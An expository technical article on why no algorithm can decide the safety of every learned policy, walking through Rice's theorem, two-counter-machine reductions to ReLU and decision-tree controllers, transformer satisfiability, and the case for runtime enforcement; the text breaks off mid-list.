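# Undecidable safety of learned policies and the case for runtime enforcement

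## Learned policies, safety requirements and undecidable questions

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is produced by training, on examples or by trial and error, rather than written by an engineer. Examples include a neural network that steers a vehicle and a language model that calls software tools. Anyone deploying such a policy will want to know whether it can ever cause an event that must not happen. For several broad kinds of policy, computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every policy of that kind. Engineers often use runtime enforcement, which adds a component that checks each action before it takes effect. How far the impossibility results support this practice depends on exactly what they establish, which requires some definitions to state.

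A car's cruise control might be a neural network that sets the acceleration ten times a second, based on the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. The forbidden event is a collision. Or a company might let a language-model agent pay its bills. The agent reads invoices, writes and runs small programs to match them against orders, and sends payments. Here the forbidden event is a payment to an account that nobody at the company has approved. Both systems may have run for months without incident, which is some evidence that they will continue to do so, but not proof.

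### Policy, plant and trace

A policy, in robotics and machine learning, is the learned rule itself, the map from observations to actions. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, use the word in this sense throughout their survey. The plant is whatever the policy acts on. For the cruise control it comprises the car, the road and the vehicle ahead; for the payment agent it comprises the accounts, the bank's interface and the suppliers who send invoices. Policy and plant running together, with each new state feeding the next decision, form a closed loop. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write the loop as a pair of equations, with N for the network and P for the plant:

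uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁)

xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

The network computes a control input u from the state x after k − 1 steps, and the plant moves to its next state based on x and u. This cycle repeats, and the equations do not specify a last step.

A trace is the sequence of states, or of observable events, in one run. A closed loop usually has a great many traces, because the car may start at any speed and distance, and a trace may never end. This causes most of the difficulty. One pass through a network is a fixed amount of arithmetic that takes milliseconds, but the question about collisions covers every starting state and any number of passes.

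### Requirements on one run and on several

A requirement is a rule that the closed loop's behaviour must satisfy. The security literature calls this a "policy", which can confuse readers from machine learning, where a policy chooses actions. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* defines a security policy as a predicate on sets of executions, which is a test that a system's whole set of possible runs either passes or fails. When security researchers write about enforcing a policy, they mean making a program obey a requirement.

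Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness in the 1970s, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined liveness. The paper treats every trace as infinite, repeating the final state forever if the run stops, and treats a requirement as a set of acceptable traces. A safety requirement is one where every unacceptable trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. "The car never collides" is a safety requirement because a collision at step 400 makes the trace unacceptable whatever the car does afterwards. A liveness requirement is one where every finite beginning has some acceptable continuation. "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness requirement because an invoice that has been unpaid for a year might still be paid tomorrow.

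The technical terms match their everyday meanings only loosely. A safety requirement need not concern injury, and a liveness failure can do more harm than a safety failure. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "Pay within thirty days" is a safety requirement because any breach is evident on the thirty-first day, and Schneider makes the same observation about access to a shared resource with a maximum waiting time. Many requirements combine the two kinds, such as "pay each approved invoice eventually, and never pay it twice". Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on single traces is the conjunction of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement.

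Some requirements concern sets of traces rather than single traces. Suppose the payment agent also negotiates with suppliers and knows the highest price the company would accept. The company wants what a supplier sees to be the same whatever that ceiling is. A trace in which the agent offers 900 euros neither satisfies nor violates this requirement, because checking it means comparing that trace with others in which the ceiling is different. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named the general class. One of its examples is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing among the three. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system meets the requirement that possible outputs be independent of the secret. If its behaviours are reduced to "output the secret bit", the system always reveals the secret, even though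 each remaining trace was also a trace of the original, compliant system. Removing traces can never break a requirement that applies to each trace separately. Secrecy is the standard example of a requirement on sets of traces, and a requirement on average response time over all runs is another.

### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A question is decidable over a class of inputs if one algorithm always halts with the right answer for every member of the class. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm eventually confirms every yes but may run forever on a no. Keller (2006), in *Notes on Effective Computability*, stresses that these terms apply to "families of tasks" that one algorithm handles in a uniform way, and never to a single task with a yes-or-no answer. If a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because an algorithm can alternate steps of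 the two confirming algorithms, and one of them must eventually confirm its answer.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. It is semi-decidable, since if the program does stop, running it will eventually show this. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that it is undecidable. Suppose there were an algorithm D that always halted and correctly determined whether any program p halts on any input w. We could then write a program G that takes the text of a program p, runs D on the pair (p, p), and loops forever if D outputs "halts" but stops if D outputs "does not halt". Let g be the text of G. When G runs on g, it loops if D outputs that G halts on g, and halts if D outputs that it does not. D is wrong in either case, so no such D exists. "Never halts" is therefore not even semi-decidable, because halting is, and if both were, halting would be decidable.

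A reduction extends this result to other questions. It is a computable translation of every instance of one question into an instance of another with the same answer. If halting can be translated into question B, then an algorithm for B would yield an algorithm for halting, so no algorithm for B exists. The translation must go from the question already proved undecidable to the new one.

For example, given any program M and input w, we can mechanically write a payment agent that first simulates M on w, with no outward effect, and then sends money to an unapproved account if the simulation ends. The agent makes the forbidden payment exactly when M halts on w, so an algorithm that judged every such agent correctly would decide halting. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes this pattern as "solve this puzzle, then open the safe" and notes an asymmetry.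 For a safety requirement on programs with a fixed input, violation is semi-decidable, because we can run the program and the record proves the violation if the forbidden event occurs. Compliance is not semi-decidable, for the same reason that non-halting is not.

The problem is worse for liveness and secrecy, where Pérez-Acle shows that neither compliance nor violation is semi-decidable in general. One example is the requirement that a program eventually answer every request. Suppose a program responds to each request by simulating M on w, and answers only if the simulation ends. It violates the requirement exactly when M never halts on w. A second program, given request number n, simulates M on w for n steps, loops forever if M has halted by then, and otherwise answers. It complies exactly when M never halts on w. A method for confirming all the violators, or all the compliant programs,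 could therefore confirm that M never halts on w whenever that is true, and no method can do this for every M and w.

### Rice's theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if that property meets two conditions. The property must depend only on what a program computes, so that two programs that compute the same thing either both have it or both lack it. It must also be nontrivial, meaning that some programs have it and some do not. Because the theorem covers every such property, there is no need to construct a separate reduction for each one.

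Keller's version of the proof reuses the wrapper. Suppose a program that loops on every input, and so computes nothing, lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.) Let q be a program that has the property. For any M and w, we can write a program that takes an input x, runs M on w and, if that run ends, runs q on x. If M halts on w, the new program computes what q computes, so it has the property. If M does not halt on w, the new program computes nothing, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decides the property would therefore decide halting.

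Rice's paper deals with programs that list numbers. If each possible action is given a number and a program lists every action it ever takes, "the list contains the forbidden action" becomes the first property he treats. He shows that this property is semi-decidable, and his main theorem then shows that it is not decidable. Requiring a policy to deliver an action at every step and never hang does not make the property decidable, because the list of actions still has no end. Rice proved the same result for programs that always produce their next value, and noted that it holds even for the primitive recursive functions, a much more restricted class whose loops all have a bound fixed before they start.

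Rice's theorem applies only to questions about a program's behavior. It does not cover questions about construction, such as Keller's example of whether a machine has fewer than 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. The theorem also ranges over all programs, so it covers the code that a payment agent may write and run, if nothing restricts that code. It does not by itself cover the cruise control, because a neural network of fixed form is not a general program. That case needs a separate proof that the closed loop can imitate arbitrary computation, which Schilling and Zimmermann provide by making a network simulate a simple counting machine.

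### A class of policies and a single policy

These theorems rule out a single algorithm that is right about every policy in an infinite class, including policies that no one would ever train. They imply nothing about whether a particular policy can be proved safe. The most common misreading of them is that nobody can prove any learned policy safe. Directly after stating his result in plain words, Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

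Undecidability does not make sense for a single policy. Once the policy, plant and requirement are fixed, the safety question is decidable, because either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" is correct. An assessor needs a proof to know which one. Such a proof often exists. For example, an agent whose program contains no instruction for sending money, and no means of running other code, will never pay the wrong account, and a reader can verify this from the program's text. A check that looks for such an instruction is conservative, meaning that it accepts no unsafe program but rejects some safe ones, such as a program with a payment instruction that never runs.

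Safety can be hard to determine even for a single program. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. He describes the conjecture as an open problem with no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The obstacle here is an unsolved problem in number theory, and a proof of the conjecture would immediately certify the program as safe.

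Every certifier that never passes an unsafe program also fails to pass some safe one. Given such a certifier, one can write a program that searches for a certificate from that certifier that the program is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The certifier can never pass this program, since passing it would make it unsafe, so the search never ends and the program does no harm. This argument proves that the program is safe, assuming the certifier is sound, even though the certifier can't pass it. One can add the program to the certifier's list, but the enlarged certifier will fail to pass a different safe program. Pérez-Acle presents his theorems as worst-case statements without a probability of harm, and they give no reason to expect that a policy from an ordinary training run is one of the hard cases.

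### Judging the policy and changing what it can do

Static verification uses the policy and a model of the plant to prove, before deployment, that a requirement holds on every run. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish it from falsification, the search for a run that breaks the requirement, which can expose a fault but proves nothing if it finds none. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, similarly define static analysis for security as a mechanism that accepts or rejects a program, in finite time, before the program runs. On their definition, a requirement is statically enforceable exactly when it is decidable over all programs. A conservative check does not meet this standard, because it rejects some programs that satisfy the requirement and so enforces a stricter one than its users intended.

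A runtime enforcer checks each proposed action before it takes effect and can allow, block or replace it. One of Hamlen and colleagues' examples is the requirement that a program never write to the boot sector of a disk, which they model as cells 0 to 511. Whether an arbitrary program will ever do so is undecidable, by the same wrapper argument as before, but an enforcer only has to recognise a write to one of those cells one step before it happens and stop it. Similarly, an enforcer that holds the list of approved accounts can block the puzzle-solving agent's payment without determining whether the puzzle has a solution. This doesn't make the policy itself safer or tell the company what the policy would have done unchecked. The requirement now applies to the policy and enforcer together, so someone has to verify that combination.

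There are reasons for enforcement other than undecidability, which may not be the main one. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody can verify the policy of a system that is still learning, because its future behaviour is not yet known and is often random. This reason would hold even if every question about finished policies were decidable, but it no longer applies once training stops and the policy is frozen. The enforcers they survey, called shields, either remove unsafe actions from the learner's options or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

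A separate theory covers which requirements an enforcer can guarantee, and secrecy seems difficult to enforce for a component that sees only one run. Even for a plain safety requirement, checking only the next action may not be enough. An enforcer can wait to block an unapproved payment until it is about to go through, because the payment does no damage before then. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. If it is 40 metres from a stationary lorry, no acceleration the enforcer could substitute will prevent a collision, so the enforcer needed to intervene earlier.

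## Why no algorithm can decide the safety of every neural-network controller

In control engineering, a controller is a policy that drives a plant in a closed loop. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide, for every neural-network controller and every plant, whether the closed loop ever reaches a forbidden state.

Other researchers had already shown that this question is undecidable for some complicated plants even without a controller. The theorem matters for learned policies because it holds even for a plant that only returns the network's output as the next state, so the difficulty cannot come from the plant. The proof reduces the halting problem to this question by turning any program for a very simple computer into a controller that reaches the forbidden state if and only if the program halts.

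### The reachability problem

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The theorem concerns networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs, and each layer's outputs are the inputs of the next. The final layer outputs its sums without applying ReLU, and the layers before it are called hidden layers. All weights and biases are rational numbers, so an algorithm can read them exactly.

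Putting the network's output straight into the plant's equation gives the closed loop as one formula:

xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, N(xₖ₋₁))

An instance of the reachability problem consists of a network N, a plant P, a set X₀ of initial states and a set φ of target states. Each set is a polyhedron, meaning the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients. The problem asks whether the loop can start in some state in X₀ and reach φ after some number of steps k. For the cruise control, φ could be the states in which the gap to the vehicle ahead is zero or less. The answer is then yes if some run ends in a collision, and no if the controller is safe.

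### Two-counter machines

The simple computer in the proof has two counters, c₀ and c₁, each holding a whole number from 0 upwards with no maximum. Its program is a list of lines numbered from 0, and a program counter, pc, holds the number of the current line. The last line is always STOP. Every other line has one of these instructions:

- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i and moves to the next line.
- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, or leaves it alone if it is already 0, and moves to the next line.
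- JZ(i, t), short for "jump if zero", moves to line t if counter i is 0 and to the next line otherwise.

Every run begins at line 0 with both counters at 0. The three numbers (pc, c₀, c₁) make up the machine's configuration, which determines everything it does from then on.

Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that even such a simple machine can imitate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is a finite program with an endless tape of 0s and 1s, which it reads and writes one cell at a time. Cutting the tape at the current cell gives two stacks of bits, each with its nearest bit on top. Moving along the tape takes a bit off one stack and puts a bit on the other. Each stack can be represented as a whole number in binary, with the top bit as the last digit. Adding a 0 to the stack doubles the number, and adding a 1 doubles it and adds 1. Removing the top bit halves the number, and the remainder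 is that bit.

A counter machine can double a number by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the counter that holds it and adding 2 to a spare counter, until the first is empty. To halve a number, it subtracts 2 and adds 1 instead. Two stacks, each stored in one counter with another as a spare, therefore need four counters. Two counters are enough if one of them holds the four values a, b, c and d as the single number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ7ᵈ. Adding 1 to b then means multiplying this number by 3, and b is 0 exactly when the number is not divisible by 3. The other counter is the spare for the multiplications and divisions.

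For any Turing machine M and input w, one can write a two-counter program that starts with enough INC lines to load the encoded input, then imitates M, and reaches STOP if and only if M halts on w. The imitation is very slow, but that doesn't affect whether the program stops. An algorithm that could tell which two-counter programs stop would decide the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

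### A network that carries out one instruction

The controller in the proof has three inputs and three outputs, one each for pc, c₀ and c₁, and it turns any configuration into the next one. Schilling and Zimmermann build it from small subnetworks they call gadgets, a construction Schilling had already presented in the slides *Reachability for neural-network control systems* (2023). The formulas below give the same results as theirs on whole numbers, with slightly fewer layers.

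The network first has to find out which line is current. For line j it computes

aⱼ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(pc − j) − ReLU(j − pc))

At most one of the two inner terms is above 0, and their sum is the distance between pc and j. If pc = j, the distance is 0 and aⱼ is 1. If pc is any other whole number, the distance is at least 1 and aⱼ is 0. The network computes this test for every line except STOP.

If line j is INC(0), its gadget adds the result of the test to both the counter and the program counter:

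c₀′ = c₀ + aⱼ

pc′ = pc + aⱼ

When some other line is current, aⱼ is 0 and nothing changes. For DEC(0) the program counter behaves in the same way, and the counter becomes

c₀′ = ReLU(c₀ − aⱼ)

Here ReLU prevents a counter at 0 from dropping to −1. If line j is not current, the formula returns c₀, because counters are never negative.

The jump takes one more neuron. For JZ(0, t) on line j, the gadget leaves both counters alone and computes

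zⱼ = ReLU(aⱼ − c₀)

pc′ = pc + aⱼ + (t − j − 1)·zⱼ

The neuron zⱼ outputs 1 only if line j is current and the counter is 0, since a counter holding 1 or more makes aⱼ − c₀ zero or negative. When line j is current, the program counter becomes j + 1 + (t − j − 1)zⱼ, which is j + 1 if zⱼ is 0 and t if zⱼ is 1. Both j and t are fixed in the program, so t − j − 1 is an ordinary weight. Schilling's slides use the same weight. The figure in the later paper gives t − j − 2, which looks like a misprint because the table beside it shows the program counter reaching t.

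The gadgets work in parallel. Each outputs a whole configuration, which differs from the input only if the gadget's own line is current. A program with m lines has m − 1 gadgets, and while the program is running, m − 2 of them copy the input unchanged. The output layer sums the gadgets' outputs and subtracts m − 2 copies of the input, which leaves the next configuration. Once pc reaches STOP, all m − 1 gadgets copy the input unchanged, so the subtraction leaves the input itself and the loop stays in the same configuration.

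Suppose the plant copies its control input, so P(x, u) = u. The closed loop is then xₖ = N(xₖ₋₁). If it starts at (0, 0, 0), then by induction xₖ is the machine's configuration after k steps, or its final configuration if it has stopped by then. Let the forbidden states be those in which pc is the number of the STOP line. The loop reaches a forbidden state exactly when the program stops. The network can be constructed mechanically from the program, so an algorithm for the reachability problem would decide whether any given two-counter program stops. No algorithm can do that, which proves the theorem.

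The gadgets are correct only for whole numbers. At pc = j + ½, the line test gives ½, which is neither yes nor no. No ReLU network can avoid this, because ReLU networks compute continuous functions and an exact equality test is discontinuous. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) notes in a footnote that an earlier undecidability proof, for neural agents without memory, wrongly assumed that ReLU neurons could build a function that rounds down. Schilling and Zimmermann's proof avoids this problem because its weights and biases are integers and the loop starts at (0, 0, 0), so fractions never occur.

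### Two controllers that differ in one connection

A small example shows the construction at work. Machine A has the program

0: INC(0)

1: JZ(1, 0)

2: STOP

Line 1 jumps back to line 0 if c₁ is 0. With j = 1 and t = 0 the weight on the jump is −2, and the whole network comes to

pc′ = pc + a₀ + a₁ − 2·ReLU(a₁ − c₁)

c₀′ = c₀ + a₀

c₁′ = c₁

Machine B is the same except that line 1 is JZ(0, 0), which tests c₀. Its network has the same neurons and weights, but the jump neuron takes its second input from c₀ instead of c₁, so it computes ReLU(a₁ − c₀). Suppose pc = 2 is the forbidden state. The two loops run as follows, with each configuration written as (pc, c₀, c₁).

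| Step | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 5 | (1, 3, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |

The two runs first differ at the second step. Both networks receive the input (1, 1, 0), so a₀ is 0 and a₁ is 1. In machine A, the jump neuron computes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, and the new program counter is 1 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 0. In machine B, it computes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the new program counter is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is forbidden.

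Simulation shows in two steps that machine B is unsafe. It can never show that machine A is safe, because c₀ keeps growing and no configuration repeats. Proving machine A safe takes an argument that covers all steps at once. At the start, pc is 0 or 1 and c₁ is 0. If that is true at one step, it is true at the next, because line 0 leads to line 1, and line 1 leads back to line 0 when c₁ is 0. So pc is never 2. A statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves is called an invariant, and people who verify programs or control systems spend much of their time looking for invariants.

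The theorem implies that no procedure can find such an argument, or a violation, for every program. For some programs, mathematicians have not yet found either one. For example, a two-counter machine can search the even numbers for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, as Pérez-Acle's program does. The translation turns that search into a network with three inputs, which is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

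### How small the network and plant can be

Schilling and Zimmermann show that reachability remains undecidable under several natural restrictions. The network can be limited to integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, with a single initial state and a target that requires only that one output equal a given whole number. Only the width of the layers grows with the program.

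The figure of six layers comes from the way the gadgets fit together and is not a threshold below which the question becomes easy. Schilling counts three layers for the line test, three for the instruction and a final one for the subtraction. Three hidden layers are enough for the formulas above, with the first computing the distances, the second the line tests and the third the decrements and jumps.

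One hidden layer also suffices if the network has more inputs and outputs, because repeated passes through the loop can replace the missing depth. The seven layers of the original network are placed side by side in one wide network as separate tracks, and each track's output goes to the next track on the following pass. After seven passes, the values have gone through all seven layers in order, and the last track returns its result to the first. Meanwhile, the other tracks process meaningless values, which could resemble the forbidden state by accident. To rule this out, seven more values act as a clock. One of them is 1 and the rest are 0, the 1 moves one place at each pass, and the target set requires it to be back at its starting place.

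An assessor usually wants an answer for a whole region of starting states, but this construction uses only the initial state (0, 0, 0). If the network for machine B starts at pc = 0.1 instead of 0, it moves to 0.9 and then to 1.9. These are not line numbers, so we can no longer infer anything directly about the program from the network's behaviour. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) removes this limitation by proving that reachability is undecidable for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per hidden layer, where all four state values lie between 0 and 1 and the initial and target sets are boxes.

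The network built by Bournez and colleagues stores each half of a Turing machine's tape as the digits of a number in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3. Nearly all points in a box contain other digits and so encode no tape. They show that no continuous function can map these invalid points to valid encodings in advance, except by sending the whole box to a single encoding. The network therefore has a fourth state value that rises above 0 as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, and never falls again. A target set that requires this value to be 0 excludes every run that starts from an invalid point and reads one of its invalid digits.

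Bournez and colleagues also point out that their construction applies to a universal Turing machine, which takes another machine's program as part of its input. This gives a single fixed network that can simulate every Turing machine, depending on its starting state. So even for one known network, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting state. An assessor who has also fixed the initial set has only one question to answer, and it may be possible to answer it.

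The argument also works for any other plant that lets the controller set the next state freely. For example, if the plant adds the action to the current state, as a motor might move a part by the distance the controller commands, then a network that outputs N(x) − x produces the same closed loop and is still a ReLU network. The argument does not cover every individual plant. The car in the cruise control example has a limited speed, and its gap to the vehicle ahead cannot encode an arbitrarily large exact number, so the theorem leaves open whether some algorithm could decide the safety of every controller for that car.

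### Why violations are easier to confirm than safety

For a single initial state and a plant that a computer can simulate exactly, unsafety is semi-decidable, as it is for programs, because running the loop exposes any violation. This method does not work for a region of initial states, because the region contains infinitely many points and no algorithm can try them all.

An algorithm can instead follow the whole region at once. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it maps a polyhedron to a finite collection of polyhedra. If the plant does the same, the algorithm can compute exactly which states the loop can be in after each step and check whether any is forbidden. Any unsafe run has some finite length k, so the algorithm finds it at step k, but if no unsafe run exists, the algorithm may never stop.

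Schilling and Zimmermann prove a more general version using automata, machines with finitely many internal states that read a string of symbols from left to right. A real number can be written as an infinite string of binary digits with a sign and a point, and a list of numbers as several such strings in parallel. A Büchi automaton reads an infinite string and accepts it if the automaton can pass through certain marked states infinitely often while reading. It can check sums, multiplication by a rational constant and linear inequalities because it only has to keep track of information such as the carry from one digit to the next. Sälzer and colleagues had shown that for every ReLU network there is a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the pairs consisting of an input and the network's output for that input.

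If an automaton can also describe the plant, it combines with the controller's automaton into one that describes a single step of the loop, and k copies of that automaton combine into one for k steps. Intersecting the result with automata for the initial and forbidden sets gives an automaton that accepts something if and only if a forbidden state is reachable in k steps. An algorithm can decide whether a Büchi automaton accepts anything, so checking k = 0, 1, 2 and so on eventually detects every unsafe loop whose plant an automaton can describe.

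The class has practical interest because it includes plants that switch between finitely many modes and follow a linear rule in each. As an example, let v be the speed of the car in metres per second, w the constant speed of the vehicle ahead, g the gap in metres and u the acceleration, which the controller sets ten times a second. As long as the car is moving forwards,

v′ = v + 0.1u

g′ = g + 0.1(w − v) − 0.005u

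A second mode can describe the car at a standstill. Schilling and Zimmermann mention adaptive cruise control as a system that such models can express. The model must be deterministic, so the vehicle ahead has to follow a fixed rule. If the controller can then produce a state where the gap is zero or less at a sampled moment, the search will eventually find it.

No similar search exists for safety. The copying plant belongs to this class, so reachability remains undecidable here, and safety therefore cannot also be semi-decidable. This limits what invariants can certify. Suppose every safe loop had an invariant in some fixed formal language, and a computer could check whether a proposed invariant was valid. An algorithm could then list every expression in the language, check each one, and eventually confirm every safe loop. Since no algorithm can do this, any language with checkable invariants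 leaves some safe loops without one. A richer language of this kind may cover some of those loops, but it will miss others.

### Earlier recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its outputs back in as inputs, so it resembles a closed loop with the copying plant built in. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) constructed a recurrent network of fewer than 100,000 neurons that simulates a universal Turing machine. They concluded that no algorithm can determine whether a given neuron in such a network ever outputs 1.

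Siegelmann and Sontag's neurons, unlike ReLU, cut off values above 1 as well as below 0, so a stored value can't grow without limit. The network instead stores a count of s as the binary fraction 0.11…1 with s ones, which equals 1 − 2⁻ˢ. If q is the stored value, q/2 + 1/2 adds one to the count and 2q − 1 subtracts one. Doubling q and cutting off at 1 gives 0 if the count is 0, and 1 otherwise. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) reduced the network to about 1,000 neurons and made it much faster, with a running time proportional to that of the machine it simulates. It also showed that it is undecidable whether a network of this type ever settles into an equilibrium from a given starting state.

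In *Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hyötyniemi (1996) did the same with ReLU neurons and whole-number counters, using increments, decrements and conditional jumps much like those of the two-counter machine. His network has a neuron for each line of the program and marks the current line by passing a value of 1 from neuron to neuron, so it doesn't need a line test. He concluded that control theory cannot have a general-purpose algorithm for analysing stability. Schilling and Zimmermann acknowledge that their own result is close to this one and describe the value of their encoding as "mainly pedagogical". The underlying result about networks in loops was therefore published well before anyone proposed to certify deep-learned controllers.

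### Decision-tree controllers

Some engineers replace a neural network with a decision tree trained to imitate it, because people can read a tree. Each branching point compares one state variable with a constant, and each leaf names an action. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proved that safety remains undecidable with decision-tree controllers. The proof again uses two-counter machines, with a plant that only adds the action to the state.

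The tree is easier to build than the network, since comparisons are what trees are made of. A chain of tests on the program counter finds the current line. For INC the leaf adds 1 to the counter and 1 to the program counter. DEC and JZ each need one further test, of whether the counter is at most 0. If we number the lines from 1, as Schilling and colleagues do, machine A becomes a tree with four leaves:

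- If pc ≤ 1, add 1 to c₀ and 1 to pc.
- Otherwise, if pc ≤ 2 and c₁ ≤ 0, subtract 1 from pc.
- Otherwise, if pc ≤ 2, add 1 to pc.
- Otherwise, subtract 3 from pc.

The last leaf carries out STOP by changing the program counter from 3 to 0. The counter can reach 0 in no other way, so pc = 0 is the target. Replacing c₁ with c₀ in the second rule gives machine B. This tree takes a few seconds to read, and with only three lines of program, that is enough to see what it will do. When a tree encodes a long program, a reader can understand every rule and still not know where thousands of applications of the rules will lead.

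The same paper proves several trained trees correct, including one that keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart for unlimited time, even though correctness is undecidable for the class as a whole.

### What the proofs depend on

All these constructions need numbers that can hold unlimited information without error. A two-counter program that imitates a Turing machine stores the whole contents of the tape in its counters, so the counters must be able to grow without limit. Limiting the size of the numbers does not by itself make the question decidable. Siegelmann and Sontag, and Bournez and colleagues, keep every value between 0 and 1 and store the information in ever more digits after the point. Siegelmann and Sontag note that the question becomes decidable when neurons output only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states.

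The proofs also rely on an unlimited number of steps. A single pass through any of these networks is short and predictable, and safety becomes undecidable only when it must hold for every later pass as well. Real controllers store numbers in a fixed number of bits and often run for a limited time. Either limit can make safety decidable, though deciding it sometimes takes more computation than any computer could perform.

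## Which other kinds of policy the undecidability results cover

The proofs about controllers depend on a loop that can run forever. Some policies run once and stop, and others can start their own programs. An assessor therefore has to establish whether a question concerns one pass through a network on inputs of a fixed size, one pass on inputs of any size, or an interaction with no fixed end. The same policy can raise more than one kind of question. "Does the cruise control ever accelerate when the gap is below five metres?" concerns one pass, and a single algorithm can answer it for every ReLU network, while "Does the car ever collide?" concerns the whole closed loop.

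### One pass through a network

On any given input, a ReLU neuron either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs 0. Once we fix which of the n hidden neurons output 0, the network computes a linear function, and the inputs that produce this pattern are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. If linear inequalities also describe the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs, linear programming can determine whether any input with this pattern leads to a forbidden output. There are at most 2ⁿ patterns, so an algorithm that tries them all always halts with the right answer, although the problem is NP-complete and the search may take a very long time.

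The sigmoid function, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), is a smooth curve that does not split into linear pieces. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects the verification of networks that use the sigmoid to a question Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical words. He asked whether an algorithm still exists when the statements may also use the exponential function, and the question remains open. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in the 1990s that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

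Any one-pass question about a sigmoid network translates into a statement of Tarski's kind, because y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore verify every such network. The converse is harder to prove, since a network multiplies values by fixed weights but never by each other. Isac and colleagues obtain multiplication of positive numbers from logarithms, using ln(pq) = ln p + ln q. They obtain the logarithm by using activation functions in reverse. A verification question can ask for numbers u and v such that σ(u) = x and tanh(v) = x, and for x between 0 and 1 these satisfy

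u − 2v + ln(1 + x) = ln x

The term ln(1 + x) comes from a much less common activation function, ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The equivalence with Tarski's problem therefore holds for networks that may also use this function. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons, verification might be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not.

In practice the open question matters only when the network's maximum output exactly equals the limit. Suppose the permitted inputs form a closed box and the output must stay below 3. A computer can calculate the network's maximum over the box to any precision, so it will eventually find whether the maximum is above or below 3, unless it is exactly 3. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the problem is NP-complete, and so decidable, if the assessor allows a small error in the output. An engineer willing to reject a network whose output comes within a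 millionth of the limit does not need an answer to Tarski's question.

### Inputs of any length

Language models are transformers, which accept inputs of varying length, and a requirement on a transformer usually covers inputs of every length. A transformer encoder reads the whole input at once, and the version relevant here outputs a single number. The payment agent's company might use one as a filter that outputs 1 to approve an invoice. The company could then ask whether the filter ever approves an invoice that lists an account number without its check code.

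*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the simplest question of this type, whether an encoder accepts any input at all. It proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every encoder of an idealised kind that theorists often study. An attention head in a transformer scores every position in the input, then uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values at those positions. The idealised encoders use hardmax, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally between positions that tie.

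The proof starts from a tiling problem. Given finitely many kinds of tile, and rules about which may go side by side and which may go one above the other, the task is to build a triangle with one tile in the top row, two in the next and so on, starting with one given tile and ending with another. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles and rules whether such a triangle exists. Each row can represent a Turing machine's tape after one more step, and the rules force each row to follow from the one above, so a finished triangle exists exactly when the machine halts.

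Written out row by row, a triangle becomes a list of tiles, which an encoder can read as its input. Sälzer and colleagues construct an encoder with four layers that accepts a list if and only if it is a correct triangle:

1. Each position i carries its own number and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. Two layers use these to compute the row and column of every tile.
2. In the third layer, one attention head fetches the previous tile, another the next tile and another the tile below. If we count rows from 0, the tile below one in row r is r + 1 places further along the list.
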